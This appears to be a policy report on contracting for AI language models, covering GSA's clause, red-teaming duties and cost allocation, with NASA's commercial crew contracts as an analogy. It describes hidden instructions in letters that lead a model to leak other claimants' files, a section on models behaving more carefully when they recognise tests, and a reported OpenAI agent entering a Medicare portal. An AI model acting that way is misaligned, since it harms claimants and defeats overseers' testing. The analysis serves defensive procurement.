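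The objection that affects price most directly is to secret testing. The March draft let the government withhold its benchmarks, data and methods. In its comments on the June proposal, BSA, a software industry association, asked GSA to use widely available evaluation methods in place of "undisclosed, bespoke government standards". A bidder that can't see the test has to charge for the risk of failing it. If it sees a one-in-five chance of failing and expects repairs to cost $2 million, it should add $400,000 to its price, and a cautious firm will add more. A rival that overlooks the risk will look cheaper because its price leaves out that amount.

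But secrecy stops developers from training their models on the test, which is why OMB wants test data kept from vendors. BSA's complaint seems fair when an agency keeps the standard itself secret, but weak when it withholds only the questions. An agency can publish a test's subject, scoring rule, pass mark and some sample questions, and withhold the other questions. Bidders can then run the samples to estimate their chances of passing.

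GSA dropped the duty to follow "unbiased AI principles", which had required a truthful and politically neutral model, and now asks for "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. But it kept the right to test for ideological content. In FedScoop's *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, said she did not know exactly what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Bidders presumably don't know either, so they will have trouble pricing a test for it.

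### What suppliers must disclose and record

Suppliers also have to disclose some of their own testing. Under the March draft, the government could ask for existing documents on the model's known limitations, its performance figures and the methods used to detect political bias. It could also ask for whatever it needed to complete the impact assessment that OMB requires for high-impact uses. The June version added protection for trade secrets. The final version no longer lists the unbiased AI principles, but FedScoop reports that suppliers must still provide documents and test methods related to them on request.

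Oddly, the only test methods singled out for disclosure are those for political neutrality, not those for resistance to a hidden instruction in a claimant's letter. This is because a 2025 executive order tells agencies to buy only models that follow principles of political neutrality. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid To Ban "Woke AI," White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* (2025) traces the disclosure duties to OMB's guidance on carrying out that order. The March draft also covered only "existing" documents, so a supplier that had never tested for hidden instructions would have had nothing to hand over and would still have complied.

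Records of the model's intermediate steps are more useful to a tester. Many systems now look up documents, call other software or hand a question to a different model before they answer. The March draft required a summary of these steps, including the reasons for choosing one model over another and links to every source used. The final version weakens this duty. According to MeriTalk, the system must provide a summary of only the steps it records, through the user interface if there is one, and through a documented programming interface with an audit trail. It doesn't have to explain the model's internal reasoning.

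Suppose a tester plants an instruction in a letter, and the model opens a second claimant's file before giving a harmless-looking reply. The tester couldn't learn this from the reply, but a record of the model's steps might show it. The supplier has considerable control over which steps its system records, so an agency that cares about file access should explicitly require in the contract that the system record every file opened.

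### Notice of changes and access to the next model

Two notice periods apply when a supplier changes a model, and an agency needs both. According to Legal 500, the supplier must give 30 calendar days' written notice before a "Material Change", such as adding or replacing a language model. It must also report, within seven calendar days, any material change that materially increases bias, weakens "safety guardrails or behavioral constraints", or makes the model less accurate or capable. Special rules cover emergency changes.

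The 30-day notice requirement is an improvement because OMB only suggests that agencies ask for notice. With a month's warning, an agency can test the replacement model before it receives any claimant's letter.

The seven-day notice can arrive after the damage is done. In the March draft, the seven days ran from when the supplier *identified* the change. Suppose a developer adjusts its model on the 1st of the month, notices on the 20th that the model now obeys hidden instructions more often, and tells the agency on the 27th. By then, the benefits office has used the weakened model on 52,000 letters (26 days at 2,000 letters a day).

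This also gives the supplier a reason not to re-test its model after each change, since it must report the problems it finds and will have little to report if it doesn't look. The March draft required the notice to describe how the supplier had evaluated the change, but that helps only once the supplier has sent a notice. A duty to run a defined test after each change would deal with the problem directly.

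Advance notice is useful only if the agency also gets access to the successor model. In March, GSA wanted suppliers to use "reasonable effort" to offer the old and new models side by side for at least 30 days before a major version replaced the old one, and 15 days before a minor one. The final clause keeps this duty in some form. Legal 500 reports that it requires the contractor to make best efforts to provide access to the successor when an outside developer withdraws the model. Legal 500 mentions no minimum number of days, so an agency that wants 30 should specify it.

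In that situation the contractor has five business days to pass on the developer's notice, and the agency gets whatever time is left. If the developer gives the contractor two weeks, the agency may have one. The agency's contract cannot make the developer give more notice than it agreed to, so the agency's only protection is to ask before award what notice the contractor's supply agreement provides.

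### Contractors that do not control the model

An integrator may know no more about a model's training than the agency does. GSA has tried three ways of dealing with this.

In March, GSA made the contractor responsible for its service providers' compliance. In June, it defined four roles in the supply chain (developer, system operator, system integrator and service provider) and wrote a separate flow-down clause for each, as Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) describes. The contractor would also have needed the company in each role to attest that it had met the requirements, according to Mondaq's *GSA Seeks Comment On Updated AI Contract Clause* (2026).

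Industry replied that much of this could not be done. The Professional Services Council (PSC, 2026), which represents government contractors, called the flow-down duties "unworkable" for developers of open-weight models, who publish a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) for others to download. Such a developer may have no contract with the integrator and may not know that it exists, so it can hardly sign an attestation. Nvidia, the chip maker, argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

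GSA largely accepted Nvidia's argument. Under the final clause, the contractor passes duties down only to subcontractors that handle government data while designing, developing, deploying, operating or monitoring the AI. It must make best efforts to vet them, and it can rely on their attestations or on existing certificates, such as a FedRAMP accreditation. The contractor doesn't have to pass the rules on foreign control down to developers of fully open models, who publish the code and training data as well as the weights, but this exception doesn't cover open-weight models.

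This is sensible for data protection, but it leaves a gap in safety testing, because a model can be unsafe whether or not its developer sees the data. Suppose an integrator runs a licensed copy of a model on its own servers. The developer never handles a claimant's letter, so the duties probably don't apply to it, yet it trained the model and is best able to explain why the model obeys hidden instructions. The integrator remains responsible to the agency, so its agreement with the developer will need to include a promise of help with testing. A FedRAMP certificate is no substitute for that testing, since it doesn't cover how a model responds to a cleverly worded letter.

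### Whether the clause requires red-teaming

The final version apparently doesn't require red-teaming, since FedScoop, Legal 500 and MeriTalk describe no such duty. The March draft never mentioned it either. Its nearest equivalent was a duty to make commercial efforts towards "continuous improvement", including regular checks of the model's answers against verified facts. Those checks are a form of testing, but they are very different from trying to make the system leak a file. The duty was also in the part of the draft on unbiased AI, and Mondaq reports that GSA replaced that entire framework with a single duty to use reasonable efforts towards accuracy.

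The rival that offered $60 million in the invented purchase could probably sign the GSA LLM clause in good faith. It would need people to send notices, report incidents and maintain records, so it couldn't cut all $12 million of safety work. But it could skip red-teaming after each model change, and most of the tests in the agency's configuration, without breaching any of the duties described above.

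The lack of a red-teaming duty in GSA's clause can be defended. The clause covers everything from a summarising tool in a small office to a system that helps to decide benefit claims, and requiring red-teaming for all of them would waste money and keep small suppliers out. BSA asked GSA to have contracting officers tailor the clause to each contract, which is reasonable, but it means that the agency has to write the red-teaming duty into its own order. If it doesn't, the supplier will have no such duty.

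### The bill for each duty

The March draft assigned only one safety-related expense, the cost of taking a system out of use after certain failures. None of the published accounts of the final clause describes a payment term for testing. Where the contract does not assign costs, they should fall roughly as follows.

| Duty | Supplier's expense | Agency's expense |
|---|---|---|
| Government tests | Access, and test interfaces if the contract requires them | Designing and running the tests, probably model usage |
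| Disclosure of test methods | Finding documents and checking them for trade secrets | Expert staff to read them |
| Notice of weakened safeguards | Watching for changes and reporting them | Re-testing, and manual work if it stops using the model |
| Access to the successor | Running two models at once | Testing the new model, probably its usage too |
| Records of steps | Building and maintaining the record | Storing and reviewing it |
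| Flow-down | Vetting and negotiating with subcontractors | None directly |

Under a fixed price, the supplier can't bill extra for the duties in the middle column, because it agreed to them at signature. A competent bidder will have included their cost in its offer. The expenses in the right-hand column are more of a problem because they don't appear in anyone's bid. An agency can follow every purchasing step, sign the clause, receive a 30-day notice and then find that it has no money to test the new model.

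The parties are most likely to disagree about who pays for model usage during testing. The clause overrides the supplier's commercial terms only where the two conflict, and a right to run tests doesn't obviously conflict with a price per token. The supplier can therefore argue that the agency may test as much as it likes but must pay the usual rate. The parties can prevent this dispute by adding a sentence to the contract that states who pays for test usage.

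### European and Australian model clauses

The European Union's model clauses put more of the testing on the supplier. Procurement specialists drafted them with the European Commission's support and revised them in 2025. There is one version for systems that the EU's AI Act treats as high-risk and a lighter one for the rest. Under the high-risk version, the supplier must run a risk-management process, test the system before delivery and cooperate with audits by the public body. An audit can cover more than GSA's right to test, because an auditor may examine how the supplier tested the system as well as how it performs today.

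The European clauses are optional, and public bodies that use them attach them to a larger contract, which must cover payment, acceptance and liability. A city that adopts them gets a duty to test but still has to negotiate the price. The drafters also had in mind a system delivered for a stated purpose. Some of the supplier's duties continue after delivery, but a contract for a frontier model has to be much more specific about what happens when the developer replaces the model a few months later.

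Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses for agencies to copy into their contracts. It distinguishes sellers that use AI to do their own work from sellers that provide an AI system, and its terms for AI systems cover testing and monitoring. This helpful distinction is close to the one GSA made in September when it exempted contractors' back-office tools. As in Europe, the buying agency has to specify the tests and what it will pay for them.

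American agencies buying through GSA must use a clause that requires rather little of suppliers on testing, while European and Australian agencies can choose clauses that require more. Under either approach, the contracting officer still has to specify which tests to run and who pays for them.

### A specimen testing duty

The text below shows what such a duty might look like for the invented benefits office. The numbers are made up, and an agency's lawyers would need to adapt the text.

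> 1. **Test.** Each round consists of 500 scripted attempts to make the model disclose one claimant's file to another person, and 80 hours of specialists devising new attempts. Both use the Agency's configuration and invented case files.
> 2. **Trigger.** A round takes place before the Supplier replaces or retrains the model or loosens its safeguards, and at least once every six months. The Supplier shall give 30 days' notice of each such change, with access to the new version throughout. The Supplier may make an urgent security repair immediately, but a round must then begin within five days.
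> 3. **Tester.** The Agency runs the scripted attempts and appoints a company with no financial tie to the Supplier to do the specialist work.
> 4. **Payer.** The Supplier provides access, technical help and model usage for each round within its fixed price. The Agency pays the testing company from the safety line item. If the Supplier chose to change the model, it refunds half of that company's bill.
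> 5. **Failure.** A round fails if any attempt discloses a file to a person not entitled to see it. A new version that fails shall not enter service. If the version in service fails, the Agency may stop the affected use and owes nothing for it until a repaired version passes. The Supplier pays the full cost of each repeat round.

If the specialists charge $80,000 a round and the supplier changes the model six times a year, their bill comes to $480,000, of which the supplier refunds $240,000. That should give the supplier some reason to group small changes together, and because it doesn't run the tests itself, it can't save money by doing them badly. It will try to build the expected refund into its price. An agency that expects very few changes might reasonably drop the refund in exchange for a lower bid.

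If all 500 scripted attempts to extract a file fail, we can say with 95% confidence that similar attacks would succeed less than about 0.6% of the time (a standard statistical rule, three divided by the number of attempts). The specialists look for other kinds of attack, because a real attacker has no reason to use only the scripted kind. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for what the specialists might have missed.

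A supplier would object most to paragraph 5. Keeping a failed version out of service means running the old one for longer, and a developer with millions of other customers may refuse to do that for a single agency. A large buyer might persuade the developer to agree, but a small one would probably have to accept the right to stop using the model without paying. It would then need enough trained staff to read the letters themselves until a new version passed.

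## Paying only when safety is shown: NASA's commercial crew contracts

The specimen testing duty keeps a failed version of the model out of service, but the supplier still collects its usual price for the old version. A buyer can also make part of the price depend on passing the tests. NASA, the US space agency, did this in 2014 when it hired two companies to carry astronauts to the International Space Station.

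Under milestone payment, the buyer pays in installments, each due when the supplier completes a defined stage. For a safety milestone, the buyer specifies what must be true, for instance that a capsule will land safely if one parachute fails. The supplier decides how to prove it and submits the evidence. The buyer's engineers accept the evidence, reject it or ask for more, and the buyer pays only on acceptance. Because the contract does not prescribe every test, the supplier can use a cheaper method of proof if it finds one.

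Delaying payment is a weak deterrent to skipping safety work. Suppose the supplier in the invented purchase could skip $1 million of red-teaming, and $2 million of its price depends on acceptance. If the agency notices the gap, the supplier has to do the work and receives the $2 million three months late, which costs it $40,000 at 8% interest. Skipping the work therefore saves the supplier money on average unless the chance of detection exceeds 96%. If the contract cancels the $2 million instead of delaying it, that threshold falls to 50%. But an honest supplier could also lose the money to a mistaken rejection, and bidders would raise their prices to cover that risk. Under either rule, the agency has to be able to judge the safety evidence well.

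### Two suppliers under the same rules

After NASA retired the Space Shuttle in 2011, its astronauts could reach the International Space Station only on Russian Soyuz capsules. In September 2014, NASA awarded fixed-price contracts to Boeing for its Starliner capsule and to SpaceX for Crew Dragon. The maximum values were $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX, according to NASA's announcement, reproduced in the California Space Grant Consortium's *NASA Selects U.S. Companies for Astronaut Transport*. The most detailed account of the payment terms is *NASA's Management of Crew Transportation to the International Space Station*, a 2019 audit by NASA's Office of Inspector General (OIG). The OIG published another report on the programme in June 2026, *NASA's Commercial Crew Program Faces Schedule Delays, Cost Increases, and Safety Challenges*. The table combines figures from these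 documents.

| | Boeing | SpaceX |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum value at award, 2014 | $4.2 billion | $2.6 billion |
| Development and test flights, as of May 2019 | $2.2 billion | $1.2 billion |
| Estimated average price per seat, 2019 | $90 million | $55 million |
| Certified to carry NASA crews | Not before 2027 | 2020 |
| Crewed missions by June 2026 | One test flight, which returned without its crew | 12 |

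Both companies had to meet the same safety standard, an estimated chance of losing the crew of no more than 1 in 270 on a 210-day mission. Nobody could fly the hundreds of missions needed to test this directly, so NASA broke its standards into hundreds of requirements. For each one, the company submitted a written notice with evidence from analysis, inspection, testing or demonstration. Boeing needed NASA to accept 827 of these notices for certification, including 597 before its first uncrewed test flight.

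The companies used their freedom differently. Boeing chose three parachutes and proposed to qualify them partly by their similarity to existing designs, an approach that required fewer full tests. SpaceX chose four parachutes and, after failures, ran 15 tests of an improved version. Both added an uncrewed test flight that NASA had not required, so a supplier that chooses its own evidence may provide more than the minimum.

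NASA and the companies disagreed about how many parachute drops were enough. Each fixed-price contract set aside up to $150 million for special studies at NASA's request, which could include extra parachute tests, so NASA in effect had a separate budget for safety work. By May 2019, it had awarded $32 million of these studies to Boeing and $49 million to SpaceX.

NASA paid for the regular missions at separate milestones, such as readiness reviews, launches and successful returns. It could pay up to 75% of a mission's price before launch. To limit NASA's losses if a spacecraft never worked, the contracts barred payments on later missions until the company had passed the ISS Design Certification Review. NASA added this restriction after its Inspector General criticised it in 2013 for paying cargo companies large sums before they had shown they could deliver.

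The milestones protected NASA's budget fairly well. By late 2019 the schedule had slipped nearly three years, but the contracts' cost had risen by no more than 5%. Boeing's extra costs had passed $2 billion by 2025, and the company had paid most of them itself, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming*.

NASA hired two suppliers on nearly identical terms, which makes this better evidence than most procurement cases, including the single tanker contract. Since SpaceX succeeded, the payment terms alone can't explain why Boeing struggled. The comparison is imperfect, though, because SpaceX had already flown an earlier Dragon to the station with cargo many times, while Boeing's Starliner was a new capsule. NASA nevertheless trusted Boeing more than the evidence justified, which the 2026 audit attributes to Boeing's long experience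 in space flight and its use of components that had flown before.

### Extra money for the supplier that was late

In 2016 NASA worried that it might soon have no way to reach the station. A SpaceX rocket had exploded on the launch pad in September and a Russian cargo launch failed in December. Boeing was 13 months late for its design review. Because NASA was barred from making early payments and Boeing needed 32 months to prepare a mission, Boeing's third mission couldn't fly before August 2020. NASA's planners saw an 18-month gap after Boeing's second mission, assuming neither SpaceX nor Russia could fill it.

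NASA agreed to pay Boeing $287.2 million above the contract's fixed prices for its third to sixth missions. In return, Boeing promised shorter preparation times and let NASA move launch dates more freely. Several officials told the auditors they also wanted to keep Boeing as a second provider. Senior managers believed Boeing couldn't afford to stay without the higher prices.

NASA OIG found that the planners had overstated the gap by counting from the launch of Boeing's second mission and ignoring the months its crew would spend on the station. Accounting for the crew's stay reduced the gap to 13 months. Spacing out Boeing's first two missions, which NASA had planned a month apart, cut it to eight months, and starting them later cut it to three. NASA was also about to buy five Soyuz seats through Boeing for $373.5 million. It made no similar request to SpaceX, whose preparation time was already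 eight months shorter.

The auditors questioned $187 million of the premium. Of that, $144 million was for speeding up two missions that NASA could have ordered later at the lower prices. The other $43 million was for flexibility that NASA bought and then wasted by starting payments on the third mission a year early. (The 2026 summary mentions only the $43 million as questioned in 2019, but a later overview by NASA OIG confirms the full $187 million.) Boeing replied that the money came from "fair and open negotiations", according to BloombergQuint's *NASA Faulted for 'Unnecessary' $287.2 Million Boeing Payment*. That may well be true, but a supplier can get favorable terms in an open negotiation when its customer fears losing it.

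NASA began those early payments in November 2018, when it waived its rule against paying for undemonstrated spacecraft. The waiver covered only the third mission, and NASA granted it to get more time to review Boeing's flight documents. This was the first time the rule had threatened the schedule. In the 2026 audit, auditors found that NASA had again authorised Boeing flights too early, and they questioned another $127.9 million.

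By contrast, NASA paid SpaceX only $17 million extra to bring forward flights that it had planned for Starliner. The two premiums are not strictly comparable, because the $17 million covers only the acceleration, not the flights themselves, and SpaceX already had a working spacecraft by then. Still, NASA had a much cheaper remedy because one supplier had already passed.

### Pressure on the people who certify

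NASA's programme office had about 360 staff, only slightly more than it had planned for certifying one company. It had expected to review the two companies at different times, but the companies' delays made the reviews overlap. In July 2019, three months before Starliner's planned first flight, NASA had not yet closed 670 of 1,803 items of evidence. The programme office told NASA's safety panel that unrealistic schedules were creating artificial deadlines.

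Both companies also moved some demonstrations from their uncrewed flights to their crewed ones. NASA's "Test Like You Fly" standard calls for tests in the same configuration as the real mission, or as close to it as possible. Yet Boeing planned its uncrewed flight without a fully working abort system, the system that carries the crew away from a failing rocket. SpaceX left its life-support upgrades to be tested on the ground and on the crewed flight. Senior officials insisted throughout that they would not let crews fly until it was safe.

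Starliner had thruster failures on both of its uncrewed test flights, and NASA accepted the risk, according to The Space Review. In June 2024, Starliner carried two astronauts to the station on its first crewed test. The capsule leaked helium and had more thruster failures, and the mission had to regain control of it before docking. NASA later brought the capsule home empty. The astronauts, who had expected to stay about ten days, returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

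In February 2026 NASA classed the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category. Nobody was hurt, but NASA (2026) said it chose the classification because there had been potential for a significant accident. SpacePolicyOnline reports that Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, put the cost at about $200 million, 100 times the category's $2 million threshold.

NASA's investigators blamed the agency as well as the hardware. They found that NASA's wish to keep two suppliers had influenced its judgement of the risk, according to Astronomy's *NASA report declares Starliner incident a type A mishap* (2026). A second supplier usually makes it easier to reject the first one's work, but NASA had made keeping both an aim in itself. The Space Review describes a belief among staff that managers would succeed only if Starliner launched.

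NASASpaceflight (2026) also reports a finding that NASA did not have enough insight into Starliner to certify it. NASA could have avoided some of this by using its limited right to Boeing's data from flight-simulator training. It never used that right, so it did not fully analyse failures in the simulator. An agency that has negotiated access to an AI model's records could make the same mistake if it has nobody to read them.

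### The contract changes of 2025 and 2026

NASA and Boeing changed the contract in November 2025, reducing NASA's firm order from six missions to four and making the other two optional. NASA also decided that the next flight, Starliner-1, would carry cargo instead of astronauts, which would let it test Boeing's repairs.

The June 2026 audit recommended that NASA defer payments for Starliner-3 milestones, as the contract allows, until Starliner is certified, according to the text reproduced in *NASA's IG* (Zimmerman, 2026). *NASA audit puts Boeing's Starliner under an even bigger microscope* (Howell, 2026) lists the other five recommendations, which include access to the companies' simulator tests of hardware and software changes. NASA agreed to all six.

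In September 2026 NASA and Boeing announced that they still intended to fly crews on Starliner. They planned an uncrewed flight in December or January and would resume crewed flights in 2028, with additional crew missions and a new rocket also planned (NASA, 2026). By late October the uncrewed flight was scheduled for January 2027, according to *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026). On that schedule, Boeing would be flying crews about eight years after SpaceX.

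### Why a model is harder to accept than a spacecraft

NASA certifies a spacecraft design once and then checks changes to it. Crew Dragon has been flying under its 2020 certification for six years. Under the specimen testing duty's assumptions, however, the supplier changes its model six times a year, so each version is in use for about 61 days. A delay as long as Boeing's 13 months on a single review would exceed the combined service life of six versions.

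The result of a model test also depends heavily on how the tester runs it. Suppose a hidden instruction in a letter has a 1% chance of making the model disclose another claimant's file. A tester who tries it once will almost certainly record a pass, but one who tries it 100 times has a 63% chance of seeing at least one disclosure, if the attempts are independent. The configuration (the tools, filters and standing instructions connected to the model) can change the result just as much. If a milestone requires the model to "resist hidden instructions" without fixing the number of attempts and the configuration, the two sides can easily dispute whether it has been met.

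Spacecraft tests have a version of this problem, which is why NASA tries to test spacecraft under the conditions they will fly in. But a language model, unlike a thruster, may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently in response. The International AI Safety Report 2026, published in February by a panel of experts chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, says models now distinguish more often between tests and real use.

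Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, also from February 2026, reports preliminary tests by Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo saw no egregious misbehaviour. But the model often remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo didn't think it could learn much about the model's alignment (whether it pursues the aims its developers intended) without substantial further experiments. A buyer waiting for that assessment before accepting the model and paying would have had no clear pass or fail.

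A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently. It may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so counting the times it mentions a test isn't a reliable measure of how often it recognises one. For the benefits office, the main danger is a false pass, in which the model is more careful with test letters than with real ones.

This weakens the assurance from the 500 scripted attempts, which put an upper limit of about 0.6% on the success rate of similar attacks if none got through. Nobody can say how many of the letters the model recognised as tests. If it recognised half and was especially careful with those, only the other 250 would be evidence about real use, and the limit would rise to 1.2%. If it recognised them all, the office would have no limit.

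The specimen duty's invented case files could make this worse if they look invented, for example if a claimant is called Test Person and has a birthday on 1 January. The office could instead plant attacks in copies of genuine letters, with names and details changed consistently. It could also run the new version on several thousand recent letters without using its answers, and compare the records with those from the tests. Suppose the model opens a file it doesn't need for 1% of the ordinary letters but for none of 500 test letters. If it behaved the same way in both, the chance of this not happening in any test letter would be less than 1%, so the office would have good reason to distrust the tests.

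That comparison works only for behaviour that turns up in ordinary work, and few claimants hide instructions in their letters. A close match would make the office more confident in its tests, but it wouldn't prove that the model treats a real attack as it treats a simulated one.

### A milestone for one version of a model

A workable milestone would apply to one exact version of the model in one configuration. For the benefits office, it might require the evidence below. The times are assumptions, and a larger system could need much longer.

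| Evidence | Who produces it | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| Exact version, filters, instructions and connected tools, with all changes since the last acceptance | Supplier | 1 |
| 500 scripted attempts, planted in altered copies of real letters | Agency | 3 |
| 80 hours of newly devised attacks | Testing company | 5 |
| Trial on recent letters, compared with the test records | Agency | 3 |
| Review of the evidence and a written decision | Agency official outside the project | 5 |

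These steps take 17 working days, or a little over three weeks, if done one after another. If the supplier gives 30 days' notice with access to the new version, as the specimen duty requires, the agency can finish before the version enters service. Without early access, acceptance would take up 23 of the version's 61 days.

A failed test leaves less time to use the new version. If repair and retesting take another ten working days, acceptance takes about 38 days in total. With early access, the new version enters service eight days late and has 53 days of use left. Without early access, it has only 23 days left, and the developer will probably have announced the next version by the time it enters service. In that case, the agency might sensibly skip the new version if the old one is still available.

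When the old version isn't available, the agency is in much the same position as NASA when it feared losing access to the station. It can reject the new version and process every letter by hand, or find reasons to accept it. The contract should require the developer to keep the old version running until the agency decides, but the developer may not agree, and a serious fault in the old version could rule it out anyway. The official who signs the acceptance should at least work outside the project and have no deadline of their own.

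Suppose $3 million of the $20 million annual service price depends on acceptance. The agency would do better to pay $250,000 for each month in which the version in service has a valid acceptance than to pay for each version it accepts. With six versions a year, it could pay $500,000 per accepted version, but the supplier would then earn more by issuing more versions, however trivial. Under monthly payment, the supplier loses money if it switches to a new version before the agency has accepted it. If the agency misses its own deadline for a decision, the monthly payment should continue, since otherwise the agency could save money by reviewing slowly.

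Some changes, such as repairing a security hole, may need to be made the same day and can't wait three weeks. The agency can then provisionally accept the repaired version on the scripted tests alone. NASA did something similar in March 2019 when it let SpaceX make an uncrewed flight with pressure tanks that had not passed qualification. SpaceX still had to deal with the risk before astronauts flew. Provisional acceptance of a model should likewise cover only the repaired version and expire after a fixed time, perhaps 30 days. If the supplier hasn't completed the other tests by then, the monthly payment should stop.

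## Allocating the cost of incidents: notice, repair, liability and indemnity

A model version that passes its acceptance tests can still fail in service. Suppose a letter to the benefits office carries a hidden instruction of a kind the tests missed, and the model starts sending other claimants' files to an outside address. Every step of the response costs money, and the GSA LLM clause sets deadlines for several steps but allocates few of the costs. Most of the allocation comes from ordinary contract law, mainly FAR 52.212-4, the standard terms for commercial purchases. GSA's clause supplements those terms without replacing them, according to Mondaq (2026), so their limits on what a supplier owes still apply.

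### Discovery and notice

The supplier may owe two different notices, each within 72 hours. For a material violation of the clause, the 72 hours begin when the supplier has "actual knowledge" of it, as MeriTalk reports. For a security incident that affects the model and may affect the confidentiality, integrity or availability of government data, they begin when the supplier discovers the incident, and the supplier must then send daily updates until it resolves the incident. Legal 500 also lists duties to preserve material for 90 days, presumably logs and other evidence, and to file a report using the form of the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA.

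Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier pays for all this reporting, which might take a few people a few weeks. Detecting the incident can cost much more, and both reporting clocks, like the one for weakened safeguards, give suppliers a reason not to look for incidents. An agency can reduce this problem by starting the clock when the supplier discovered the incident or reasonably should have, and by specifying what the supplier must monitor.

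Notice takes longer when the contractor doesn't run the model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that most contractors are integrators, which can answer only for what they control. If the developer takes 72 hours to tell the integrator, and the integrator takes another 72 to tell the agency, the office will have put 12,000 more letters through the model in those six days. If the developer never handles government data, the flow-down requirement may not apply to it, and it could take longer than 72 hours to tell the integrator. The agency could ask for the developer to notify it and the integrator at the same time.

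GSA also narrowed the security notice requirement between June and September. The June draft covered any incident affecting a contractor or third party that handled government data, while the final version covers only incidents affecting a model used in the contract. It might not require notice if a thief copied claimants' letters from an integrator's storage server without touching the model. It is also unclear whether notice is required if the model wrongly tells 5,000 people that their benefits have ended. The model's answers are government data, so a lawyer could argue that errors affect the data's "integrity". An agency would do better to list harmful answers as incidents in its own order.

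Changing the notice requirement to accept existing reports saves money at little risk. For systems with FedRAMP accreditation, a report that the supplier already files under other federal cybersecurity rules can count as the notice if it contains substantially the same information and the contracting officer receives it at the same time.

### An intrusion outside the contracted service

A notice term helps a buyer only if the buyer's own contract includes it. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent (an AI system that can operate software by itself) gained access to an Australian portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The GSA LLM clause did not entitle Australia to a warning, because it applies only to GSA's own contracts and the orders under them.

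An identical clause in an Australian contract might not have helped either. GSA's security notice applies to incidents that affect a model the supplier is using to perform the contract, but in this case the model was the intruder. An agency's contract to buy ChatGPT for its staff might not cover an OpenAI agent entering one of the agency's websites from outside.

The 72-hour period also starts when the developer discovers the access, however long ago it occurred. In a hypothetical case, an agent enters a portal on 1 June. The developer finds the entry in its records on 10 July and tells the portal's owner on 13 July. The developer has met the 72-hour deadline, but the owner has gone six weeks without knowing. Australian privacy law generally requires the organisation that holds people's data to notify them of a serious breach, and the organisation can't do that until it learns of the breach.

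An agency could ask its supplier to report any unauthorised access by the supplier's models to the agency's systems, whether or not it happened through the contracted service. It could also require the supplier to review its agents' activity records at least weekly, which would limit how long such access goes unnoticed. The supplier would pay for the reviews and want to recover the cost. It might also reasonably object to making this promise separately to thousands of customers, so a general law may be a better place for the duty. Without a contract or such a law, the portal's owner would have to base any claim for its costs on the law of negligence or computer misuse.

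### Containment and the right to suspend use

The quickest way to contain the leak at the benefits office is to stop using the model. FedScoop reports that the final GSA clause lets the government suspend use "at any time". The June draft allowed a suspension only until the supplier had satisfactorily dealt with the performance problem. The agency therefore doesn't have to prove a fault before it acts, which matters in the first few hours.

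But the right to stop using a service doesn't include the right to stop paying for it. At a fixed $20 million a year, the office pays about $55,000 a day for the model, or $1.6 million over a 30-day suspension. If one person can handle 40 letters a day and costs $400 a day, the office also needs 50 people to read the 2,000 daily letters, at another $20,000 a day. Under the standard commercial terms, the agency can seek a price reduction for a service that didn't meet the contract, but it has to show which requirement the service failed.

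An agency that pays by use avoids the first expense. In September 2026, GSA announced a OneGov agreement under which agencies pay for ChatGPT by the token, with no platform fee, minimum order or spending commitment. An agency that suspends use under those terms incurs no new charges.

Under the specimen testing duty for fixed-price contracts, the agency stops paying for the affected use if the version in service fails a test. The same rule could apply after a confirmed incident. A supplier would be right to refuse a broader rule under which the agency owed nothing during any suspension, because the agency could then suspend the service whenever its budget ran short.

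### Investigation and repair

The agency needs the model's logs to learn which files left its systems, but it may not own those logs. According to Mondaq, the final clause excludes metadata and logs from the model outputs the government owns. The 90-day preservation duty helps at first, but a claimant may not notice identity theft until months later. An agency handling sensitive files should ask for a longer period and for a copy of the relevant logs as soon as an incident begins.

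Each side normally pays its own investigators. An outside team of six specialists working for four weeks at $300 an hour each would cost $288,000. The agency could pay that bill at first and recover the money if the team traces the fault to the supplier.

This provision matters more when the safety line is cost-reimbursed, because without an exclusion the supplier can bill the agency for investigating and repairing the supplier's own mistakes. Under the government's usual inspection terms for cost-reimbursement contracts, the supplier must redo defective work, but the government normally reimburses the cost, without an additional fee. An agency that wants the supplier to bear those costs has to write that into the line item.

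Under a fixed price, the supplier pays for repairs. The commercial terms let the government require the supplier to replace defective goods or perform a defective service again at no extra charge, and seek a lower price if neither is possible. GSA's regulations, issued by Koses, have a more detailed rule for manufactured supplies. The supplier must replace, repair or otherwise correct defective items, as the government chooses, within 30 days of notice and at no cost to the government. If a whole batch is defective and the government prefers to keep it, the price is reduced.

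These rules work best when the parties agree on what counts as defective. A drawing may specify the diameter of a bolt, but a contract that only promises access to a leading AI model doesn't specify how often the model may follow a stranger's instruction. The pass mark in the specimen testing duty would give the agency a standard to enforce. Even then, a repair that the supplier pays for can create new expenses for the agency. The developer may fix the leak by making the model ignore anything in a letter that resembles an instruction, including a claimant's request to update an address. The agency then pays to adapt its own software and procedures to the change.

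### Losses beyond the repair

The largest costs often come after the repair, and the standard commercial terms protect the supplier from many of them. Unless an express warranty provides otherwise, a contractor doesn't owe the government "consequential damages" for defects in items the government has accepted. These are, roughly, losses that result from the buyer's particular circumstances rather than from the defective product's lower value. The cost of notifying claimants and correcting their records could easily count as consequential damages, though the two sides would probably dispute this. An agency that wants to recover those costs should list them in an express warranty.

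An agency that signs a written acceptance for each version gets better evidence before use, but also makes it easier for the supplier to argue that the limit applies. The acceptance form should therefore preserve the warranty.

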